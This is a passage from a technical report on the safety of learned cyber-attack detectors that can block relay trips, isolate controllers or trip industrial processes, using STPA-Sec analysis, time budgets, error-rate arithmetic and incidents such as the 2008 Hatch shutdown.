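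Saber and colleagues measured a decision time of 1.2 milliseconds for the AC detector on a real-time simulator, with the relay logic and the network sharing one processor core. They note that modern relays operate within a few milliseconds. But the network's 10-millisecond data window is centred on the moment the relay detects the fault, so the window isn't complete until 5 milliseconds after detection. The 1.2 milliseconds is probably computing time alone, which would make the full delay a little over 6 milliseconds.

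The transformer relay has more time. It should detect a fault and trip within two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid, and DistilBERT takes 5.39 milliseconds on average. However, the researchers ran it on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and a relay has to meet its deadline even in the worst case.

All of these test cases came from the same simulations as the training data. The transformer cases varied especially little, with the generators' output ranging only from 350 to 360 megawatts. The data for the earlier transformer detector by Jahromi and colleagues covered a wider range, 200 to 400 megawatts, but only one type of fault, a short circuit across all three phases. Their autoencoder learned to reconstruct such faults and blocked the trip for anything it couldn't reconstruct well. It made no errors on the test cases, but nobody tested it on a single-phase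 fault. It might also reconstruct such a fault badly, and would then block a trip that the transformer needed.

Adding noise to a detector's input gives some idea of how it performs outside its training conditions. When Saber and colleagues added noise at about 1% of the signal's size without retraining, the lowest accuracy on any AC line in the microgrid fell from 99.67% to 97.13%. The highest error rate therefore rose almost ninefold, although they call the loss of accuracy marginal.

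The transformer results are more worrying. At the heaviest noise level, about 3% of the signal's size, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 99.84% to 89.61%. The published figures imply that attacks made up roughly 7% of the test samples. Missing every attack would therefore lower accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, so the remaining errors must be real faults that the model classified as attacks. By this calculation, the detector blocked between about 3% and 11% of needed trips. Saber and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as slight and recommend precise measuring equipment.

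Two conventional neural networks in the same comparison stayed above 99.7% accuracy at every noise level, and on clean data their attack detection rates were only about one percentage point below DistilBERT's. On this evidence, either would be a better choice for a veto. DistilBERT lets engineers see which measurements it weighted most heavily, but the decision must be made within milliseconds, so they can use that information only after the event.

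In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, Abdelsamie, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) show that attackers can make a deep-learning detector classify an attack as a real fault with small, calculated changes to the remote measurements. This is a good reason to use the detectors that rely only on local measurements, despite their trouble with sympathetic tripping.

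### A false alarm leaves the fault on the line

For the detectors in earlier sections, a false alarm meant an unnecessary action and a missed attack meant no action. A veto reverses this.

| Detector's verdict | The fault is real | The measurements are false |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, so the trip goes ahead | The relay disconnects a faulty line | The relay disconnects a healthy line |
| Attack, so the detector blocks the trip | The fault stays on the line | The healthy line stays in service |

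When a detector can block trips, a false alarm suppresses a trip that the grid needs, which STPA counts as an unsafe control action. If the detector misses an attack, the wrong trip goes ahead, as it would have without the detector.

Two papers can report the same false-positive rate but describe opposite dangers, because a "positive" is an attack for a trip blocker and a fault for a fault detector. A false positive therefore blocks a legitimate trip in the first case and causes a wrong trip in the second.

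To see which error dominates, suppose a line has five real faults a year and one false-tripping attack every ten years (both figures are invented), and its relay has a detector with the error rates measured for the AC line.

- The detector blocks $5 \times 0.005 = 0.025$ needed trips a year, or one every 40 years.
- It misses $0.1 \times 0.017 = 0.0017$ attacks a year, or one in almost 600 years.
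- It prevents $0.1 \times 0.983 = 0.0983$ wrong trips a year, or about one every ten years.

The detector is more accurate on faults than on attacks, but real faults are so much more common that wrongly blocked trips outnumber missed attacks by almost 15 to 1. Both errors are rare because the detector runs only when the relay has detected a fault. It therefore makes about five decisions a year on this line, whereas a monitor may make one every second.

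Whether the detector is worth having depends on how the harm of a blocked trip, $C_b$, compares with the harm of a wrong one, $C_w$. If the line has $f$ faults and $a$ attacks a year, and the detector blocks a share $b$ of the faults and misses a share $m$ of the attacks, it does net good when

$$\frac{C_b}{C_w} < \frac{a\,(1-m)}{f\,b}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so the detector helps as long as a blocked trip is less than about four times as harmful as a wrong one. If attacks came once a century instead of once a decade, the limit would fall to 0.39, and the detector would help only if a blocked trip did less than half the harm of a wrong one. That is hard to believe, because a blocked trip leaves a short circuit in place.

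The limit is just as sensitive to the detector's error rate. If the detector actually blocked 2.4% of needed trips, which the test on 200 faults can't rule out, it would block 0.12 needed trips a year and prevent fewer than 0.1 wrong ones. The published test is too small to show whether this detector would help or harm the line in the example.

Saber and colleagues consider the blocked trips acceptable because backup protection would clear the fault a little later. This is reasonable for a single line with sound backup, provided the backup relay doesn't need the same detector's approval. But backup protection often disconnects more of the grid. Most of the trips that the AC detector blocked were for high-impedance faults close to the relay, where the differential current is small, and other relays may also have difficulty detecting such faults.

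The example leaves out another argument for the veto, which is that it could help prevent a coordinated attack. Grids can usually survive the loss of one line, so an attacker who wants a blackout would try to trip several. Together, those trips would do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, so the harm assigned to a wrong trip should be higher wherever such an attack is plausible. Switching the veto on only during periods of heightened threat would keep much of this benefit while blocking fewer needed trips.

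An attacker could also turn the veto against the grid by making a real fault look like an attack. The microgrid paper leaves out attacks that stop a relay from operating during a real fault, partly because a remote attacker can't predict when a fault will happen. That reason seems weak, because sympathetic-tripping attacks also depend on unpredictable faults, and the attacker waits for one. An intruder inside the communication link could also wait for a fault on the protected line and then send measurements that trigger the veto.

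### Learned detectors that order the trip

A learned detector could instead replace the relay's rule. A false alarm would then cause a wrong trip, and a missed fault would cause no trip unless another relay acted. Protection engineers call the ability to avoid wrong trips "security" and the ability to catch every fault "dependability".

Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested both detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line with two circuits. Each detector received voltages and currents from eight relay locations and produced a result every 2.5 milliseconds, based on the previous 20 milliseconds of data. For each detector, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest faults while giving false trip signals in no more than 0.1% of the fault-free windows used to set it.

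Three of the detectors were learned: gradient-boosted trees (a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), a convolutional neural network and logistic regression. The fourth was a simple rule that responds to imbalance between the three phases.

| Detector | Missed, fault just started | Missed, fault developed | Faults followed by a false trip signal |
|---|---|---|---|
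| Gradient-boosted trees | 2.1% | 0.007% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional network | 10.8% | 0.008% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 29.3% | 1.99% | 16.8% |
| Imbalance rule | 99.97% | 38.3% | 19.1% |

The first two columns of results count 20-millisecond windows. The last column counts whole simulations in which the detector gave at least one false trip signal after the fault had cleared.

All three learned detectors scored above 0.999 on AUC-ROC, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes (1 is perfect). But logistic regression missed about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the trees did, so a high AUC-ROC gives almost no information about whether a detector is good enough to trip a line.

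The last column matters most for a detector with authority. After a fault cleared, only 0.12% to 0.16% of windows contained a false trip signal, but each simulation had several hundred overlapping windows, so at least one fault in nine was followed by a false signal. This was probably because the currents had not yet settled. A detector that controlled a breaker directly could disconnect equipment just as the grid was recovering.

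For the trees, a stricter threshold that cut the allowed rate of false trip signals to a tenth reduced the share of faults followed by a false signal from 11.3% to 1.6%, but raised the share of missed windows from 0.007% to 0.195%. The convolutional network did better overall at this setting, missing 0.039% of windows, though a false signal followed 2.1% of faults. In 17 of 60 test runs at the original setting, the rate of false trip signals on new simulations exceeded the limit, by up to 1.9 times. Requiring several trip signals in a row might remove more of the false ones, but Oelhaf and colleagues did not test this, and clustered errors would weaken this safeguard too.

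Oelhaf and colleagues chose the imbalance rule as a deliberately limited reference. It can hardly detect a balanced fault across all three phases, and it missed 98.6% of the windows containing one. A real relay combines several functions, so although the learned detectors appear far better than this rule, the comparison is not evidence that they beat conventional protection.

They also tested the detectors only on grid conditions close to those in training. The test faults were new, but they came from the same simulated line, with perfectly synchronised measurements. Fault resistance, the electrical resistance at the point of the short circuit, never exceeded 10 ohms, whereas the microgrid simulations went up to 200 ohms. Missed trips were most common near the 10-ohm limit. The data also contained no harmless disturbances, such as switching a line or energising a transformer. These events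 can produce the sudden changes and high-frequency energy that the trees partly rely on, so the trees' wrong-trip rate in ordinary operation is unknown.

Another simulation shows how a change in the grid can cause wrong trips. In *Grid Monitoring with Synchro-Waveform and AI Foundation Model Technologies* (2024), a learned detector caught every instance of one type of fault at the relay that should respond first, and 99.91% at its backup. But a relay on a neighbouring part of the network wrongly tripped 7.8% of the time, because a generator further down the line was feeding current into the fault. As more small generators connect to local grids, a detector trained before they were added could often encounter this situation.

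None of these papers reports a learned detector that orders or blocks trips on a working grid. The most realistic tests of detectors that block trips used real-time simulators, and Oelhaf and colleagues state that their results don't show readiness for deployment. A sensible next step would be to run one beside a working relay for several years, recording its decisions without connecting it to the breaker. Even if it made no errors, showing with 95% confidence that it blocks fewer than 0.5% of needed trips would take 600 faults. Collecting that many would take 120 years on a line with five faults a year, so utilities would have to pool records from hundreds of lines.

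## Actions that come too early, too late or last too long

A detector can identify an attack correctly, choose a sensible response and still cause an accident because it acts at the wrong time. STPA-Sec is well suited to finding these cases because two of its four types of unsafe control action concern timing and duration.

There appears to be no published STPA-Sec analysis of an industrial detector with authority to act. The closest work analyses plants or other kinds of adaptive system. Khan and Madnick, in *Cybersafety*, study the generator and electrical distribution of a small industrial power plant. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs*, apply a related method to a test rig for a nuclear plant's condensate water. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) covers systems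 that change their own configuration. None of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed is about an industrial attack detector. The analysis below is therefore a new application of the method and has not been tested at any plant.

This example uses the simulated reactor of Cárdenas and colleagues, with a learned detector in place of their linear model. The detector can replace the pressure reading with a learned prediction, isolate the pressure controller's network segment, or trip the feed by closing both feed valves.

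### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The losses are injury or death, damaged equipment and lost production. Four hazards can lead to them:

- H1: The reactor pressure exceeds 3000 kPa.
- H2: The liquid level falls so far that gas escapes through the product line.
- H3: Steps in a start-up or shutdown happen in the wrong order or at the wrong time.
- H4: The plant stops when it did not need to.

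H3 follows the chiller analysis by Khan and Madnick, which treats a broken sequence and broken timing as hazards in their own right.

Operators are at the top of the control structure. They choose set points and can take over the valves. Four control loops are below them. The first uses one feed valve to control the production rate, the second uses the purge valve to control the pressure, and the third uses the other feed valve to control the share of gas A. The fourth uses the first feed valve to control the pressure, but only when the purge valve can't move any further. A simpler controller keeps the liquid level steady by adjusting the outflow of product.

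Cárdenas and colleagues point out that no loop in this plant commands all the valves or receives all the measurements. This division limits the damage one faulty loop can do. The detector, which belongs between the operators and the loops in the diagram, receives every measurement and command, and its three actions affect both feeds and the purge. Adding it therefore removes some of the protection that the division provided.

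The analysis assumes that an isolated pressure controller can still move the purge valve but holds the last reading it received. It also assumes that the detector receives valve positions over separate wiring. A real plant would normally have an independent safety system, but the analysis leaves it out so that the detector's constraints don't depend on another system correcting its mistakes.

| Type of unsafe action | Replace the pressure reading | Isolate the pressure controller | Trip the feed |
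|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | A false low reading makes the controller close the purge valve (H1) | An intruder keeps sending false readings (H1) | The pressure passes the limit (H1) |
| Present | The reading was right and the prediction is too low, or the detector replaces the wrong sensor's reading (H1) | The controller can't respond to a real change in pressure (H1) | The plant was healthy (H4) |
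| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pressure has already left the range where the prediction is accurate (H1) | The controller holds a false reading (H1), or a start-up stops halfway (H3) | The feed stops while product keeps flowing out (H2) |
| Too long or too short | The prediction drifts away from the real pressure (H1) | Operators can't change the set point after the attack is over (H1, H4) | The feed restarts before the purge valve is working normally (H1, H3) |

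### The time budget

An action comes in time only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{actuate}} + t_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

The terms on the left are the times needed to detect the attack, confirm it, and move the valve or breaker, and the time the process takes to respond. $T_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the time until the process reaches the unsafe state.

Safety engineers already use a similar rule for conventional trips. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, requires the combined response time of the sensor, the logic and the final element (usually a valve) to be less than the process safety time minus an allowance for error in the trip setting. A common rule of thumb is stricter and allows only half the process safety time. Dearden explains that the margin allows for ageing, as valves begin to stick and sensors get dirty. Allowing half the time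 covers equipment that slows by about 7% a year for ten years. A learned detector may also slow down if the process gradually changes and attacks become harder to distinguish from normal operation, but nobody seems to have published a yearly figure for this slowdown.

It also matters when process safety time starts. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* uses the definition from the standard IEC 61508, in which it starts when something fails. Dearden starts it when the measurement reaches the trip point, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* claims that practitioners have muddled the term so badly that the committee for a related standard, IEC 61511, is dropping it.

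The choice makes a large difference on the reactor. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time from an alarm to the hazard as

$$T = \frac{P_{\text{limit}} - P_{\text{alarm}}}{\text{rate of pressure rise}}.$$

When an attacker halved the pressure reading, the real pressure took 13.2 hours to rise from about 2700 to 3000 kPa, an average of 23 kPa an hour. With an alarm at 2900 kPa, the formula gives 4.4 hours between the alarm and 3000 kPa. But during that attack the received reading would be about half the true pressure, so it would never reach 2900 kPa and trigger the alarm. For a detector meant to catch false readings, the available time therefore has to be measured from the start of the attack.

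The reactor takes at least ten hours to become unsafe, so the half rule would allow five hours for the whole response. If detection takes two hours and a person takes half an hour to confirm the attack, two and a half hours remain for the valves to move and the process to respond.

A transformer relay may have only 33 milliseconds to act. The language model that can veto its trip takes about 5 milliseconds to run, leaving about 28 for everything else. The model also reads a 20-millisecond window of measurements, and any part of that window recorded after the relay detects the fault reduces the remaining time. If the whole window came after detection, about 8 milliseconds would remain.

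A time budget can't cover hidden attacks, because there is no upper limit on how long they take to detect. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) gives a cautious estimate of how long a system can be under an undetected attack and still stay within its limits with a chosen probability. The owner then makes sure that no attack can last longer than that, for example by regularly reloading the control software from a trusted copy, whether or not there has been an alarm. The method assumes a linear system and doesn't cover an attacker who has also corrupted the detector's software.

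### Where a person fits

Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that allows at least 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. In that time the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it.

| Process | Time available | Can a person confirm first? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reactor | At least 10 hours | Yes |
| Xylene distillation column | Well under 20 minutes | No |
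| Water pump or pipe | About a minute | No |
| Generator with no load and full field current | 12 seconds | No |
| Transformer relay | 33 to 50 milliseconds | No |

The column's times are measured from the alarm in three simulated faults: a compressor that lost its cooling, a blocked vapour outlet and a falling liquid level. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm to an operator would not be an effective safeguard against any of them. The column and the reactor are both chemical plant, so the type of industry is a poor guide to whether an operator has time to respond.

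The guideline's 20 minutes may also be too short for a learned detector. A high-pressure alarm identifies the variable to check, but a high anomaly score calculated from dozens of signals doesn't. A plant should time its own operators with the detector's real alarms before relying on the figure.

The need to act faster than a person can doesn't by itself justify a learned detector. In the generator example from Khan and Madnick's *Cybersafety*, an attack on the voltage regulator could destroy an $11 million machine in seconds. Their remedy was a conventional relay, costing about $6,000, that trips when the ratio of voltage to frequency reaches a fixed limit.

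On the reactor, the three actions can have different levels of authority. The detector can replace the reading at once, because wrong replacements did almost no harm in the published simulations. The trip can wait for a person's decision and happen automatically if nobody responds before a countdown ends. The half rule allows five hours from the start of the attack, which may have begun two hours before the alarm, so the countdown should be a little under three hours. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, mentions a method for estimating when an attack began. A reliable estimate would often allow a longer countdown.

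### Acting before the evidence is sufficient

Many detectors compare one score with one threshold, but stopping the plant may require much stronger evidence than replacing a sensor reading for an hour. When ten hours are available to respond, tripping the reactor on the first alarm is seldom justified.

A second alarm from the same detector is weak confirmation because false alarms tend to come in bursts. Confirmation has to come from a source the detector doesn't already use, such as a second, separately wired pressure sensor or an operator reading a gauge beside the reactor.

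Another approach is to make the response depend on how close the process is to its limit. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes a controller that favours performance when the system is far from danger and safety as it gets closer. The controller was tested on a simulated attack on a drone's motor. On the reactor, this approach would prevent a pointless trip at 2700 kPa. But the attacker may be falsifying the reading that shows how close the limit is, so the reactor would again need the second sensor. The paper describes guarantees under sensor attacks as an open problem.

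The detector must not isolate the controller or trip the feed until an independent source confirms the attack or the countdown expires. An engineer can test this constraint in simulation by lowering the threshold until false alarms are common, as Cárdenas and colleagues did, and by adding stuck valves and faulty sensors. If an operator answers each alarm within 30 minutes, there should be no isolations or trips.

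### Acting after the process has moved

Isolating a controller can prolong the effects of an attack after the attacker loses access. In the published test, the controller held a true pressure reading when the reactor lost its signals, and the pressure stayed safe. If an attacker had already halved the reading when the detector isolated the controller, the controller would hold a value of about 1350 kPa and keep the purge valve closed to raise the pressure. The real pressure would then continue to climb.

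Replacing the reading just before isolation can still leave the purge valve too far closed. Like many controllers, this one bases its output partly on the sum of past errors, and by then that sum has pushed the valve towards closed. If the replacement reading equals the set point, the controller has no error to correct, so the valve stays where it is. The detector has to replace the reading, wait until the valve returns to its normal opening, and only then isolate the controller. If there is no time to wait, the isolation command should also move the valve to a preset position.

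The detector must therefore not isolate the controller while the controller holds a suspect reading or the purge valve is away from its normal position, unless the isolation command also moves the valve. To test this, an engineer can start the attack in the simulator and isolate the controller after ten minutes, one hour, two hours and five hours. In each run, the real pressure should stay below 3000 kPa for as long as the isolation may last.

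A late trip causes a different problem. After the feeds close, the reaction continues to turn the remaining gas into liquid, so the pressure should soon fall. But if product keeps flowing out, the liquid level falls too. Akintoye and Harrow simulated a similar case on their column, in which the feed stopped, a level sensor failed and the outlet valve opened fully. They assumed that vapour would break through once the liquid filled less than 5% of the sump. On the reactor, this could happen if an earlier isolation had also cut off the level controller, for example because both controllers shared a network segment.

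The trip has to close the product outlet at a safe liquid level, and the detector has to check that every valve has moved. STPA also covers correct commands that the equipment doesn't carry out, such as when a valve sticks. A tester can hold each valve open in turn and check that the detector reports the failure within the time budgeted for actuation.

### Interrupting a start-up

A start-up looks unusual to most detectors. The records of a plant that runs for months at a time may contain thousands of hours of steady operation and only a few start-ups, so false alarms are likely when an interruption is most dangerous. In Khan and Madnick's chiller, the compressor can seize if it starts before its lubricating oil reaches the right temperature and pressure. An isolation before the compressor starts could prevent the controller from getting the oil readings it has to check.

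Suppose the reactor's feeds open a few minutes before its pressure loop starts. If a detector isolates the pressure controller during those minutes, gas keeps flowing into a vessel whose purge valve is closed. Isolating the controller an hour later would be much less dangerous.

During a start-up, the detector should be given the current step of the sequence and a list of the actions that are safe in that step. Turning it off would also prevent mistimed actions, but it would give attackers an obvious time to strike. If no action is safe, the detector should only raise an alarm, or hold the sequence at the next point where the plant can safely wait. The signal for the current step should come from somewhere an intruder can't write to, such as a key switch, and it should expire once the longest normal start-up time has passed.

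Testing how an action's timing affects the process takes few runs in a simulator. For a process start-up with 12 steps and three possible actions, it takes 36 runs to try every action once in every step, and 72 to try each at the beginning and end of every step.

### Predictions that drift during a replacement

While predictions replace sensor readings, nothing corrects a wrong prediction. A learned predictor that normally uses recent readings may have to use its own earlier predictions instead, so small errors can build up.

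If the error grows by at most $d$ kPa an hour and the margin below the limit is $m$ kPa, the half rule gives a maximum replacement time of

$$T_{\text{max}} = \frac{m}{2d}.$$

With a margin of 300 kPa and a hypothetical drift of 10 kPa an hour, the replacement could last 15 hours, but only three if the purge valve were partly blocked and the drift rose to 50 kPa an hour. The time limit must therefore be based on the worst credible fault.

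Measuring $d$ requires no attacks. An engineer can take records of normal operation, hide the pressure readings from the predictor after a certain point and see how quickly its output drifts from the real values. Simulations can add blocked valves and leaks, which are rare in the records.

No replacement may last longer than $T_{\text{max}}$, so the detector also needs a safe action for when that time runs out. Returning automatically to the suspect sensor would give control back to the attacker, and continuing the replacement would exceed the limit. On the reactor, the reasonable choice is a controlled shutdown unless an operator has found another way to measure the pressure. A test should include a run in which nobody responds.

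### Isolation that outlasts the attack

Detecting the start of an attack is often easier than detecting its end. The paper on control barrier functions leaves estimating the end of an attack to future work, and *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* found many papers on detection but relatively few on recovery.

Isolation makes it harder to decide when to reconnect because it can remove the evidence of an intruder. Once a pressure controller's network segment is cut off, suspicious messages from outside can't reach it, so their absence doesn't show that the intruder has left. Traffic on both sides of the break should still be copied to the detector over a one-way link.

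An isolated controller keeps its old set point even when the plant's needs change. For example, operators may want a lower pressure because a downstream unit has stopped. Cárdenas and colleagues tested lost signals for 20 hours, and their results don't cover longer periods or a plant whose set points have to change.

Each isolation therefore needs a time limit, and 20 hours is the most that the published test could support. Eight hours, or one shift, seems more sensible because the people who saw the isolation begin would still be there to deal with it. Near the end, a person should have to choose between reconnecting the controller, renewing the isolation and shutting the plant down. If nobody chooses, the plant should shut down, because automatic reconnection would help an attacker who waits. Operators must also be able to work the purge valve by hand throughout the isolation.

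Staff can test much of this while the plant is running normally. During a planned trial, they can isolate the controller, change the required pressure and see whether the operators can reach it using only the local controls.

### Handing control back too soon

A system can be in danger just after an attack ends. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) analyses a modelled control system under attacks lasting between 10 and 300 time steps. The system had about a 67% probability of being in an unsafe state at some point in the 11 steps after the attack ended, but the probability of any alarm by the end of those steps was only about 13%. A detector whose authority to act ended as soon as the attack stopped would have missed much of the danger.

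The reactor pressure may still be high when the false readings stop. If the detector switches the controller back to the real sensor at that moment, the controller's input could jump from a predicted 2700 kPa to a measured 2900 kPa. The controller would then open the purge valve sharply, which is at least the right direction. A downward jump is worse. If the prediction had been too high and the purge valve was wide open, the controller would start closing the valve while the pressure was already changing quickly, and could overshoot.

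*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) defines safe recovery strictly. The recovery path must avoid every state that is unsafe or vulnerable to attack, and every state from which events the controller cannot control could lead to one. The second condition matters on the reactor because a path can stay below the 3000 kPa limit and still come so close that an ordinary disturbance would push the pressure over it.

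For the reactor, the detector should hand back control only when the sensor agrees with an independent measurement, the pressure is within its normal range and the purge valve is moving no more than it normally does. The pressure never exceeded 2757 kPa in the attack-free simulations without false alarms, so that is a natural upper limit for the range. All three conditions should hold for at least as long as the slowest normal swing in pressure, and the detector should keep its authority to trip for several hours after handing back control.

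A tester can end the replacement at many points in a simulated recovery, with and without a second attack just after the handover. If the real pressure exceeds 3000 kPa in any run that met the conditions, the conditions are too loose.

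## Wrong actions and conflicts between controllers

A detector can meet the timing constraints and still respond to an attack that isn't happening or act on the wrong equipment. The response then adds to any problem the plant already had. An attacker can provoke any of the actions below by imitating the symptoms that trigger it.

### Faults that look like attacks

Sensor drift, stuck valves and leaking pipes are far more common than attacks on a plant. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, argue that most detectors derived from process data can't distinguish such faults from attacks. They compare pressure readings from a water distribution testbed during a staged leakage attack and during a fault that resembled a leak, and the two sets of readings look the same to a statistical detector.

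They also interviewed 19 people, including testbed researchers, security experts and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen of them had not adopted any method of telling faults from attacks, or had not come across one that was even nearly reliable. The sample is small and mixes researchers with plant staff, so it can't be treated as a survey of industry.

Mistaking a fault for an attack matters because plants respond to the two so differently. When a measurement is abnormal, maintenance staff normally keep the process running while they investigate, and for a serious fault they fit a spare part or switch to a redundant line. A suspected attack can shut a plant for hours. Ahmed and colleagues warn that a detector that mistakes faults for attacks could shut down whole units unnecessarily. With a passive monitor, a maintenance engineer can still recognise a worn-out sensor before anyone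 stops the plant.

Suppose a plant has 20 sensor faults a year and one attack every ten years (both figures are invented). A detector that never raised an alarm on a healthy plant would still respond to 200 faults for every attack. Adding a classifier that distinguishes faults from attacks with 99% accuracy would cut the number of faults treated as attacks from 200 to two over ten years, but about two out of three of its "attack" labels would still be wrong.

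The harm this does depends on the action. On the simulated reactor, some responses to a suspicious pressure reading suit several causes, while others suit only one.

| Real cause | Replace the reading with a prediction | Switch to a second sensor | Isolate the pressure controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings sent over the network | Helps | Helps | Stops the messages, but the controller may hold a false value |
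| A broken sensor | Helps | Helps | Leaves the controller with the bad reading |
| A stuck purge valve | Hides a real change in pressure | Does no harm | Leaves the controller unable to follow the pressure |

If a broken sensor reads low and the detector responds by isolating the controller, the real pressure rises and the engineer who could correct the reading remotely can't reach it. Until evidence other than the process readings points to an intruder, the detector may take only actions that would also be safe if the cause were a fault, which on this plant means switching to the second sensor.

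Ahmed and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that could help distinguish an attack from a fault. Network traffic may show that somebody is intercepting messages, which a worn sensor can't cause. Faults tend to appear suddenly and at random, whereas an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to change a sensor and an actuator together. Engineers can also produce data on known faults in advance and train the detector on it, which they can't do for unknown attacks.

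The paper doesn't test these proposals, and some would mislead a detector in ordinary situations. Sensor drift is gradual rather than sudden, and a failed power supply can affect a sensor and an actuator at the same moment, much as a coordinated attack would. Published scores are little help either. Lamberts and colleagues say the usual evaluation compares a detector's alerts with the attacks labelled in a dataset, and they left fault detection out of their review. A detector could score very well without anybody checking how it treats a broken sensor.

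### Missing data at the Hatch nuclear plant

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power. Krebs (2008), in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, traces the shutdown to a software update on one computer in the plant's business network. The event did not involve an attacker or a learned detector.

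The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too. In Krebs's account, the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) includes the plant's notification from the day of the event, which describes a real loss of water. The reactor lost its feedwater, and the safety system shut the reactor down when the water level fell to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Two emergency systems started at 35 inches below zero and restored the level after it had fallen to about 60 inches below zero, roughly 90 inches above the fuel. The cause was still under investigation when the plant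 sent the notification.

Both accounts could be right if the reset led the control system to cut off the feedwater, though neither describes that step. The safety system would then have responded correctly to an accurate measurement, after the ordinary controls had acted wrongly on data that no longer described the plant.

Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, told Krebs that utilities pay about $1 million a day for replacement power after such a shutdown. He was more concerned that every automatic shutdown puts demands on the safety systems, and something can go wrong each time. He also expected that similar events had happened at non-nuclear plants, which don't have to disclose them. If so, the public record understates how often automatic systems act on bad data.

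A learned detector could easily make the same mistake. Its software needs a number for every input, so it may fill a gap with zero, an average or the last value received, and the fitted rule then treats that number as a measurement. A detector with authority to act therefore needs a separate "unknown" state for data that is missing, frozen or recently reset, and it must not trip or isolate anything based on an unknown value.

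Company technicians at Hatch knew that computers on the business and control networks could communicate in both directions, but the engineer who installed the update didn't know that a restart would reset both machines. Engineers later removed the network connections between the affected servers. Where such connections have to stay, staff should limit the detector to giving advice before they update any computer that supplies its data, and restore its authority only after checking the values it receives.

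### Isolating the wrong device

A symptom often appears at a different device from its cause. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a tank with a motorised inlet valve and a flow sensor. A valve failure changes the flow reading, but a sensor failure does not affect the valve.

A detector that ignores this asymmetry can help an attacker:

1. An intruder opens the inlet valve and makes it report that it is closed.
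2. The flow sensor correctly reports that water is entering the tank.
3. The detector finds that the two signals contradict each other, classifies the flow sensor as compromised and isolates it.
4. The PLC loses the only reading that showed the flow, and the intruder still controls the valve.
5. The tank overflows unless the PLC or an operator responds to the rising level.

The detector correctly indicated that an attack was under way and that one of the two signals was false. An evaluation that counted only detected attacks would record this as a success.

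An automated response can also isolate the wrong device on the network. When staff replace a failed PLC, they may give its old address to a different machine, and an outdated inventory then lists the wrong device at that address. Several instruments may share one address behind a gateway, so isolating one compromised instrument disconnects them all. These problems could matter more for a learned detector, because its anomaly score may not identify a specific device.

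The detector should isolate a device only if it can identify the device in two ways, such as by its address and its physical switch port, and only if separate evidence shows that the device is the source of the problem. If the suspicious messages continue after the isolation, either the detector has cut off the wrong device or the intruder controls more than one. The detector can't easily distinguish these cases, so it should stop isolating devices and call a person. Otherwise, it could isolate one healthy device after another while searching for the compromised one.

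An engineer can test this in a simulator by swapping the addresses of two devices without updating the inventory. The detector should refuse to isolate either of them.

### Operators who can't see or control the process

Isolation can cut off the people who run the process. In June 1999, a fuel pipeline ruptured near Bellingham, Washington, killing two children and an 18-year-old and injuring eight others. Krebs recounts that investigators found a computer failure just before the accident had locked out the control room, so technicians couldn't relieve the pressure.

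A detector could contribute to an accident even when it responds correctly to malware. Suppose a contractor's laptop infects an operator's workstation on a pipeline, and the detector isolates the workstation. Ten minutes later, a valve downstream closes for an unrelated reason. The pressure rises, but the workstation still displays the values from before the isolation. Even if an operator hears about the problem by telephone, the workstation can no longer stop the pumps. The pipe bursts, although neither the closed valve nor the isolation would have been enough to burst it alone.

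If the controls fail but an operator can still see the pressure, they can send somebody to the pump. If the controls work but the displayed values are old, each command the operator gives may make things worse. A frozen screen is more dangerous than a blank one because the operator has no reason to look elsewhere.

Plants can tolerate some of this if they have alternatives. On the day of the Hatch shutdown, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, control room computer displays at Turkey Point Unit 4 in Florida stopped updating, and restarting them didn't help. The unit stayed at full power, presumably because operators had other instruments. Vermont Yankee lost its dedicated telephone line to the regulator that day but could still use others. If a plant's telephones share a network with its controls, one isolation could cut off both the displays and the telephones needed to call for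 help.

Operators must always have at least one place from which they can see the essential measurements and stop the process, and the detector may not isolate the last such place. This goes further than the rule that Patzer and colleagues proposed for redundant network connections, because a control panel does not count if it is a 20-minute drive away or if nobody on the shift knows how to work it. Each screen should also show how old its values are. Staff could test these requirements fairly well with a drill in which they isolate the main workstation during stable operation, change one set point, and time how long operators take to notice and correct it from the remaining panel.

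### A trip that endangers other equipment

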